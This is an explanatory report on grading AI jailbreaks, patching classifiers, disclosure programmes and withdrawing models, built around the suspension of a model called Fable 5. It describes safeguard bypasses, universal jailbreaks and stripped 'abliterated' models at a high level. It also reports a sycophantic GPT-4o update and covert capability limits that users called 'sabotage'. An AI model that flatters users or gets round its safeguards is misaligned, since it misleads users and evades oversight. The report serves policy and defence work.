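Anthropic does not score depth separately, although its ease-of-weaponization score rises when the model does more of the work. A separate score would have helped in assessing the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked on single questions within hours and, less reliably, on agentic tasks within days. On the CNAS axes, an assessor could grade the jailbreak's breadth and its growing depth separately instead of arguing over whether it was "universal".

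CNAS also treats unlocking already available capabilities as low severity, but has no rule that ends the assessment at that point. Under its scheme, a widespread jailbreak that worked deep into agentic tasks could still cause concern even if its first known outputs were harmless.

Neither scheme has an axis for the setting where people use the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous against a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the established 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. Anthropic modelled its own scale on it.

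### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the suspension scores CJS-0, the lowest possible grade, because weaker models could match its results. If that is right, the government forced a worldwide shutdown over a jailbreak that provided no capability gain.

The government's account leads to a higher grade, though how much higher is guesswork. Officials were worried about the abilities that the gap in the safeguards could expose. If the same technique could have produced Mythos-level hacking from Fable 5, the capability gain might be 3 or 4. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on more than one vulnerability. Ease of weaponization would probably be modest, since Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability is harder to judge. A confidential report from a trusted company scores 0, but CNAS wrote that, according to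 the reports that reached officials, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. If they had all found the same technique within days, it can't have been hard to find. These scores could add up to a medium or high grade.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about capability gain. The scale would have been useful in June for making that obvious, but it would not have resolved the disagreement. As drafted, the capability-gain axis measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, and both sides could have cited the same outputs and still disagreed about what else the technique could get the model to produce. Resolving that would have taken an experiment like the one thezvi proposed.

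The draft allows for dangerous combinations, so the officials could also have asked Anthropic to raise the grade because of the UK institute's unfinished jailbreak. But it is unclear whether an assessor can raise a grade after scoring has stopped at zero.

The bypass also shows that a jailbreak can unlock output that Fable 5's classifiers should block and still score zero for severity. In the same July post, Anthropic lists exploit development as a "high-risk dual use" that the classifiers should block, and it says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers got the model to write code that demonstrated an exploit. That kind of output looks more serious than the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that Anthropic described on June 30, but an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

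### Should only added ability count?

Anthropic relied on this comparison from the first evening. In its June 12 statement, it said that the jailbreaks it had seen were either benign or gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. In safety-case terms, Anthropic was retreating from a control argument (the safeguards prevent misuse) to an inability argument (what got past the safeguards did not make attackers more capable).

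There are good reasons to judge a break's severity by how much it adds to what attackers can already get from other tools. Withdrawing a model disrupts its users, and it protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another model the same day. A severity scale that ignored other tools would lead developers to treat a break that revealed decades-old hacking knowledge as an emergency.

The argument becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and attackers break the safeguards on all five. Each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers can get the same help from the other four models. Every jailbreak is then graded CJS-0 and all five models stay on sale, even though together they may have made attackers much more capable than they were before the models existed.

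Gradual progress in other models also makes a jailbreak less serious. A jailbreak that unlocks an ability unique to one model is severe. If rivals and open-weight models have the same ability a year later, the jailbreak is only informational, even if nobody has fixed it. Progress also changes what the classifiers should block. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it counts the ones they can find as low-risk. More requests therefore become low-risk as other models improve.

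For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's 2025 report uses a fixed baseline, defining harm as what AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023. Under that definition, if five models were broken, each would count as a serious problem. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful over time. Once an ability is permanently available in models that anyone can download, a company could be condemned for offering it long after withdrawing its own model had stopped making any difference.

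A sensible compromise would be to compare a jailbroken model only with tools that give the same help without a jailbreak. The Fable 5 bypass would still score zero if Anthropic's account is right, since the other models gave the same help without a bypass. But if five companies' models all had broken safeguards, none of the companies could justify its own release by pointing to the other four.

Whether jailbroken rival models count as available tools already matters. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for many AI developers, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If jailbroken rivals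 count, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the baseline for everyone else.

### The developer as its own assessor

Under the draft scale, a company could grade the failure of its own model. The rule against lowering a grade gives less protection than it seems to, because a developer that can't overrule the total can still give low scores on the axes that produce it. A single zero for capability gain ends the process, and that score depends on which other models the developer tests, how hard it tries with them, and whether it looks beyond the outputs in the original report.

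Outsiders already complain about this kind of control. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has contacts at several developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but "contest severity", set their own repair timelines and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring systems, and calls for an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to take over the work. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of OWASP's project to score AI vulnerabilities.

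CNAS proposes that the US government do the assessment, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported attack, trying variants of it and testing it on models across the industry. Trying variants would help most, because it would show what else a technique can unlock. A government assessor has biases too, and an administration feuding with a company might grade jailbreaks of that company's models harshly. But if the government and the company both published their scores for each axis, outsiders could at least see where the scores differed.

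### A poor fit for biological weapons

Anthropic designed the scale for hacking, and some of the scoring choices would work badly for biology. A technique that helps only novices scores lower on capability gain than one that helps experts, but Anthropic's protections against biological weapons were mainly meant to prevent help for people with only a basic scientific background, because they far outnumber trained virologists. Breadth is also a less reliable guide in biology. A technique that works on only one problem scores 0 for breadth, but if most weapons projects fail at that step, solving it could matter more than answering a hundred easier questions.

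Uplift is also much slower to measure. A developer can quickly test whether eight other models reproduce a piece of exploit code, but for biology, Anthropic had to recruit people. In a trial for its 2025 report, 24 novices with science backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the last had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

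That result supports the zero-uplift rule, because this jailbreak got past the safeguards and still seems to have given people little useful help. But with only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also took days, so nobody could have run it in the 90 minutes officials gave Anthropic on June 12. In a biological emergency, a developer would have to act before it knew the capability gain, so it should not treat an unmeasured gain as zero.

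### Has anyone adopted the scale?

Anthropic seems to use its own grades, judging by its September statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum says all its member companies have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A shared system would stop each company from inventing its own, but it would still come from the companies whose models it rates.

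Anthropic's draft sets no level at which a model should be withdrawn. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised on June 30 to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and even for that case it did not mention withdrawal. CNAS lists cutting off public access as a possible response, after patches, broader safeguard changes and identity checks, but does not say which combination of grades would justify it.

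For years, US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws mainly by CVSS severity scores. According to Resilient Cyber, the government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with a decision framework, because a severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. A withdrawal threshold based on the CJS grade alone would have a similar weakness, because the grade mostly ignores repair time. A CJS-3 jailbreak that the developer can fix in an hour may need only a patch, while a CJS-2 jailbreak that nobody can fix for months may be a reason to take the model down.

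## What can a developer do short of withdrawal?

A developer that learns of a serious break can retrain a classifier, cut off some users, limit how fast everyone can use the model, block requests on a whole subject, or do several of these at once. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts the options into five groups. It covers only hosted models, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on a downloaded copy.

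### The range of corrections

A developer can restrict who uses a model by blocking particular people or by admitting only approved users. A list of approved users also lets it keep emergency services connected, for example, while it removes everyone else. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* shows that only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 version of Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a milder measure for the public version, which the company trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags a researcher by mistake, Astra will therefore refuse some requests that it would accept from a colleague.

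A developer can limit how often a model is used by capping the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications. This slows down anyone who needs many attempts to find a jailbreak. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, someone limited to ten attempts a day would have about a 10% daily chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who could make 100. But caps also stop programmers whose AI agents send hundreds of legitimate requests. Developers rarely present usage caps as a response to jailbreaks. Anthropic capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 when the model returned in July, but it did so for pricing reasons.

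Developers can also restrict a model's capabilities or features, for instance by filtering outputs, shortening its memory of a conversation or stopping customers from training it further. Fable 5's classifiers are one such restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic also secretly limited how useful the model was for AI research, then walked the policy back a day after launch when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Secrecy gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users can't tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic now tells users when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.

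Restrictions on use cases forbid certain purposes. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
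| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Penetration testers pay most for this arrangement. They do much the same things as criminals, and a classifier can't see the client's permission.

The last group of measures is shutdown, which happened to Fable 5 in June. O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdown to damage customers' applications more than targeted restrictions would, and they worried that customers would move to competitors.

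### Planning for a break

O'Brien and colleagues adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the first stage, preparation, the developer lists likely threats, sets triggers for action, decides who may act, and arranges backups for customers whom an interruption would harm. In one of their scenarios, a model misbehaves while the chief executive is asleep, and the security team shuts it down on its own authority because the plan allows this. They also advise developers to write exceptions into any contract that guarantees service, so that they aren't under contractual pressure to switch a dangerous model back on. After the June suspension, Anthropic began setting up a 24-hour team to watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

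In the next stage, monitoring and analysis, staff collect signs of trouble, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass the serious ones to someone who can decide what to do. If there are too many false alarms, staff learn to ignore the system. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days mainly to support this stage.

In the execution stage, the developer contains the damage and repairs the cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account, but the repair may take weeks of retraining and testing. If the design has already spread, containment has failed, but the repair still protects against the next person who tries. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 to comply with the export controls. The suspension also contained the bypass, and Anthropic trained the new classifier while the model was offline.

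In the final stage, recovery, the developer tests the repair, restores service and works out why it missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want outsiders to take part in the testing, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did before Fable 5 returned. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, which should show whether a previously fixed weakness has returned in a new model.

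### How a patch works

Most public research on patching concerns classifiers. The usual method has five steps:

1. Staff reproduce the reported jailbreak to confirm that it works.
2. A language model writes many variations on it, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Staff retrain the classifier on the original attack, the variations and a set of harmless requests.
4. They adjust the score at which the classifier blocks a request, and check how many harmless requests it now refuses.
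5. They test the new classifier and deploy it.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six known jailbreaking techniques and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the defence one successful example of each technique and generated 1,000 variations from it. They then attacked the models again, using both the same techniques and altered versions that were new to the defence.

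Without the variations, the retrained classifier still let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and altered versions. With the full set, it let through about 1.3%. The researchers also tried simple text patterns that block tell-tale phrases, which worked well against the original techniques but much less well against the altered ones.

Anthropic used the same method in its 2025 experiment on rapid repair, and its June 2026 patch for Fable 5 also involved training a new classifier. The results are not strictly comparable, because the attacks differed:

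| Test | Attacks after the patch | Effect on attacks | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Same techniques, new requests | Success rate down 99.6% | Slightly more refusals |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Altered techniques | Success rate down 93.6% | Same classifier as above |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Later attacks by the same pool of testers | Success rate down 95%, to 0.53% | Refusals up from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions |
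| Anthropic, 2026 | The technique Amazon reported | Over 99% blocked | More refusals in coding and debugging, with no figure published |

The first two results probably understate how often honest users would be wrongly refused. Peng and colleagues measured false refusals on ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so the test resembled what the classifier had been trained on. In the biology case, Anthropic thought it could undo much of the increase by training on more examples of advanced but harmless biology. That is plausible, but the 2025 report doesn't show that it worked.

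The altered techniques are the most relevant test of whether a patch generalises, and a 93.6% reduction from one example is impressive. But the researchers chose the alterations in advance. A real attacker would see which attempts failed and keep changing the approach, perhaps after reading about the defence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### How fast is fast enough?

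Retraining is the quick part. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment it took well under an hour, though deployment could take days.

OpenAI has reported one of the fastest complete repairs. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack on the AI model, CAISI could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks because the attack depended partly on conventional software flaws. A programmer can fix such a flaw permanently, but retraining a classifier only makes its mistakes rarer.

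The Fable 5 patch took longer, but the 18 days before the government lifted its controls included negotiations and official testing as well as building the classifier.

In all these cases, the response time is counted from when the developer learns of the break, but an attacker can start using it earlier. Peng and colleagues simply assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer some time after sending it. If recognising it takes three weeks, it hardly matters whether retraining takes 40 minutes or four hours.

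### Finding out about breaks

A developer can offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report ways to break the safeguards, but this does little good if criminals pay more. Anthropic's 2025 rewards for universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards started at $1,500 and rose with the breadth and quality of the jailbreak. The company estimated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled attacker.

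These programmes require a lot of secrecy. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one that helps with weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. It was also legally unclear whether someone who found a technique that worked on several companies' models could warn the other companies. So a bounty can help one company fix a vulnerability that its competitors' models still have.

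Anthropic's newer programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking is more open. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other developers. But it pays nothing, which makes it less attractive to people who might otherwise sell their findings. Barton-Cooper says that xAI, by contrast, sent only an automated reply when he emailed in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon.

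Under one proposal, an independent clearinghouse would receive jailbreak reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. Researchers could publish their findings after developers had a limited time to make repairs. A similar system has handled software flaws since 1988, and this one would keep competitors informed. It would also give more people access to working jailbreaks before anyone had patched them, so the clearinghouse would need very good security.

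Bounties reach only people who are willing to report what they find. To catch the rest, a developer has to monitor its users, which reduces their privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each conversation separately is insufficient because sophisticated attackers spread a task over several sessions and accounts, so the company needs stored records to connect the pieces. Anthropic also wants to detect when customer credentials have been stolen, which shows up as a change from normal behaviour.

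Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, couldn't accept Anthropic keeping their data. Before Fable 5, eligible companies could arrange for it to keep none. Some companies must limit who sees privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and if another company stores such data, they have to change contracts and notify their own customers.

In September 2026 Anthropic offered a compromise that will let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic. Warnings will go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to read anything. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal and noted that OpenAI had already announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping prompts and outputs. But Anthropic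 still lists at least 30 days of storage as the default for Fable and Mythos models. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can go without storage for their own internal applications.

The arrangement makes sense for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and will want to act. It is a weaker check when the customer's own staff are the attackers, since the warning may reach them. Under the temporary exemption, the usual classifiers still run, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to check for an attack spread over several weeks.

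### Fallback models and vetted access

A developer can block more requests if it sends them to a weaker model, as it does with Fable 5, because the user usually still gets some answer. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Fable 5's fallback, Opus 4.8, did not meet that condition because it could find the same software flaws.

A developer can extend this approach to nearly a whole subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. As a result, people asking about their lab results got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic considered this better than delaying the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

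Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Health and classroom questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

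Vetted access is meant to help the professionals whom such classifiers block. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for security work in February. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI later described three levels:

- Everyone could use the model for ordinary tasks such as reviewing and patching code.
- Verified defenders got more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real.
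- Specialists with stronger verification could use a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks on systems.

The programme is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI tells individual members who have trouble getting in to check their identity verification and hardware security keys, which are physical devices that make an account harder to steal. These precautions are worthwhile because an approved account is valuable to an attacker. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed theft of a trusted customer's credentials as a possible but unlikely route to weapons help.

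Vetting delays access and excludes some users. In 2025, Anthropic manually checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. In biology, Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme, run with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models. Other biologists must use weaker models for professional research.

### What if the next technique works?

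Each patch responds to a technique that has already succeeded. Attackers can invent another, and the developer may never catch up. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A developer facing that many jailbreaks can't sensibly fix them one at a time, and needs better safeguards before patches can do much good.

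Where the basic safeguards are stronger, defenders don't need to stop every technique, as long as finding a new one takes so much work and attracts so much attention that most attackers give up or lose their accounts. Anthropic similarly argues that to get months of help with a weapon from a private jailbreak, an attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did, and then keep it secret.

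The figures from Anthropic's 2025 experiment show how patching can make attacks more visible. Before the patch, 11% of the later attacks succeeded, which corresponds to about nine attempts per success. At 0.53%, an attacker would need about 189, nearly all of them failures that monitoring could notice. If the company closed an account after 20 failures, the attacker would use up about nine accounts for each success. Identity checks would make those accounts harder to replace. (This treats each attempt as an independent draw, which is generous to the defence, because an attacker who finds a reliable prompt can use it again.)

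Better evidence comes from OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which began attacking the company's biology safeguards in May 2025. Over several months the institute's testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded with software fixes, changes in enforcement and further training for its classifiers. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the safety monitor's reasoning. A real attacker would have had neither advantage and would probably have been banned before finishing.

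After months of repairs, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but they took more work and set off more warnings. This supports the argument about effort and visibility, though the account comes from the company whose product was tested.

The argument applies better to biological weapons than to hacking, because a weapon-maker who needs months of advice has to keep the jailbreak working and the account open throughout. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single output can cause substantial harm. They thought the developer might notice a new technique in time if attackers tried it on trivial requests first, but nobody can count on that.

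Some jailbreaks may have no quick patch, a possibility included in Anthropic's draft severity scale. The developer could then block the whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology, and exempt vetted users. Blocking hacking this way would be much harder, because debugging and security work overlap so heavily that a broad block would make the model worse at ordinary programming. A technique that hides the subject of a request might also get past the broader block.

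O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company that runs out of lesser measures. Attackers get through its filters faster than it can patch them, and its model produces instructions for a biological weapon. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into those accounts and keep misusing the model, so it takes the model offline for everyone.

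## Can a released model really be taken back?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from all users within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even after a successful withdrawal, attackers keep whatever they have already obtained. Companies also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

### Hosted models

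A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, and the partners can complicate withdrawal. Many businesses use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and some providers have wide rights over the models they offer. For instance, under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access, and to take particular care when a partner has the weights. A partner with its own copy could keep serving the model after the developer stops, by mistake or because its customers depend on it. Whether it has to stop depends on contracts that outsiders mostly can't read. Partners had little reason to resist in June 2026, when the government had issued an order. They might ask more questions if a developer, without such an order, asked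 them to stop serving a model because of a jailbreak they hadn't seen.

The developer also has to close every route to the model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in August 2025, other companies' software could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. That was fine for a change of product line, but in a safety withdrawal, attackers could use the same route to keep reaching the model.

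The weights still exist after a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues count destroying the model as the most extreme form of shutdown. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A developer can repair and re-release a preserved model, but someone can also steal it.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can copy, run and pass on. Developers lose control of the model once they publish its weights, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

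Developers who release a model's weights also lose control of most safeguards. As with stolen weights, users can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. The only common safeguard in the model itself is its training to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove that.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). This figure probably overstates the number of distinct models, since people often publish many versions of one model, and it doesn't show how many could help with a serious attack.

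George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models were getting almost as good as frontier models, so anyone could have such abilities "with no guardrails". His company sells protection against hackers and benefits from such warnings. But Anthropic's tests support his claim in at least one case, because the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

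In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not retract the weights once they were released, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Before releasing the model, called gpt-oss, in August, OpenAI's staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version fell short of the level at which the company requires strong safeguards.

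OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss with an inability argument, the safety-case term for a claim that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. A control argument would have been worthless because attackers could remove the controls. A jailbreak of gpt-oss therefore matters very little, since the case for release did not depend on the model's refusals. A new method that made the model much more capable would matter a great deal, and OpenAI could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

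Some researchers are trying to build protection into the weights themselves. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered dangerous biology out of the training data so that their models never learned it. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, far more than earlier defences had survived. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and they were small for 2025. The approach also looks harder to apply to hacking, because a model that hadn't learned about software flaws would be bad at programming.

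### What remains possible after a download

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but that plenty of others remained. Delisting a model makes it harder to find and may deter casual users, but it doesn't remove existing copies. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic outputs. Other people had already downloaded it and put it back online.

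OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an "irrevocable" right to copy and use the material, so the company gave up the legal means of recall along with the technical one. Meta's Llama licence is stricter. It ends if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A business that hosts the model for paying customers would probably comply, but a criminal planning to attack a power grid will not.

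Such businesses matter because the largest open-weight models need servers with several specialised chips, and many people rent access instead of buying the hardware. O'Brien and colleagues suggest computing power as an additional point of oversight, and Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These measures could reduce the number of people who can easily run a dangerous model, but they would be less useful against an attacker who rents chips without revealing their purpose, or against a model small enough to run on a desktop computer.

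A developer can also decline to publish the next model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that his company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Withholding later models slowly makes the old release less dangerous for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. It helps less with biological threats, because a better AI model doesn't make people immune to a virus. The policy also works only if other developers do the same. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

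### What does a withdrawal prevent?

Suppose two new attackers a day obtain a jailbreak for a hosted model. The developer finds out after 10 days and would need another 20 to fix the flaw. Withdrawing the model on day 10 keeps 40 of the 60 attackers from using the jailbreak. If three quarters of those 40 can get equally good help from another model, the withdrawal leaves only 10 without it.

In general, the share of attackers that a withdrawal stops is

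(1 − *s*) × *r* / (*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the number of days before the developer finds out, *r* is the number of days a repair would take, and *s* is the share of attackers who can switch to an equally useful model. In the example this comes to one sixth. If the repair took one day instead of 20, it would be about 2%.

The formula fits hacking, where one session may give attackers all they need. It is too pessimistic for biological weapons if Anthropic is right that such projects need help over weeks or months. The 20 people who obtained the jailbreak before day 10 would still be in the middle of their projects, so the withdrawal would interrupt them too. The share stopped would then be closer to 1 − *s*.

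The outcome then depends on *s*, which is close to zero if the withdrawn model has a dangerous ability that no other model has, and close to one if the same help is available elsewhere. An attacker who has to switch will also look for the weakest safeguards, so withdrawing a well-guarded model could send attackers to one of the models that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak.

Abilities can also leak into other models. In a process known as distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the copy stays in use if the original goes offline. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in its November 2026 models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

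### Why companies avoid it

The obvious obstacle is money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that companies gain from having the best model on the market. When OpenAI merely cancelled an upcoming model in September 2026, some users promised to move to Anthropic. A company that withdraws its best model loses sales immediately, and some customers may never come back.

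Withdrawing a model is harder when businesses have built products on it. They spend time testing the model and adjusting their instructions to suit it, and a replacement may behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues note that people can discover new ways to improve a model's performance long after launch, by which time many other systems may depend on it. Withdrawing a model over a danger found in the first week is therefore much less disruptive than doing so a year later. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended in June, which was close to the best case, but the suspension still caused an outcry.

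Customers also expect warning. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is too long to wait in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contract exceptions, which would remove one excuse for delay but make the product less attractive than a rival's with firmer guarantees.

Withdrawing a model also damages the company's reputation and exposes it to legal risk, because it effectively admits that the safeguards failed. Competitors who care less about safety may benefit. Companies could reduce that advantage by agreeing in advance to respond to similar breaks in the same way, but each would still have a reason to delay withdrawing its own model.

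Ordinary users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI underestimated this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Some people had built their work around the older model, and others treated it as a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get it back.

### What have companies taken back before?

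Companies have removed AI products of their own accord several times:

| Product | Why the company removed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, March 2016 | Users got it to post racist messages | Microsoft later launched a different chatbot |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Historically inaccurate pictures | The feature returned for some paying users six months later |
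| An update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | The previous version replaced it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI wanted users to move to GPT-5 | It returned after protests, and OpenAI removed it again in February 2026 |

The April 2025 rollback is the best example of the process working. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that the model was too eager to please, which it considered a safety problem because the model might reinforce users' delusions or encourage risky behaviour. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

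OpenAI later explained how it came to release the update. The training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

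The rollback was easy because the update was only a few days old, the earlier version was ready, and few customers could have come to depend on the change. None of this was true in August, because GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. OpenAI also had no urgent reason to insist on the removal, since it had removed the model to simplify its product, not because of a new danger. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

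OpenAI could give users what they wanted in August with little apparent downside, so that case doesn't show that users can veto a withdrawal. A company that believed its model was helping someone build a weapon would find protests easier to resist. But it would have to explain the withdrawal to users who had noticed nothing wrong, perhaps without being able to describe the jailbreak.

Soon after Google suspended the feature, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks. A company will agree to a pause more easily if it expects the pause to be short, but it may be wrong about how long the pause will last.

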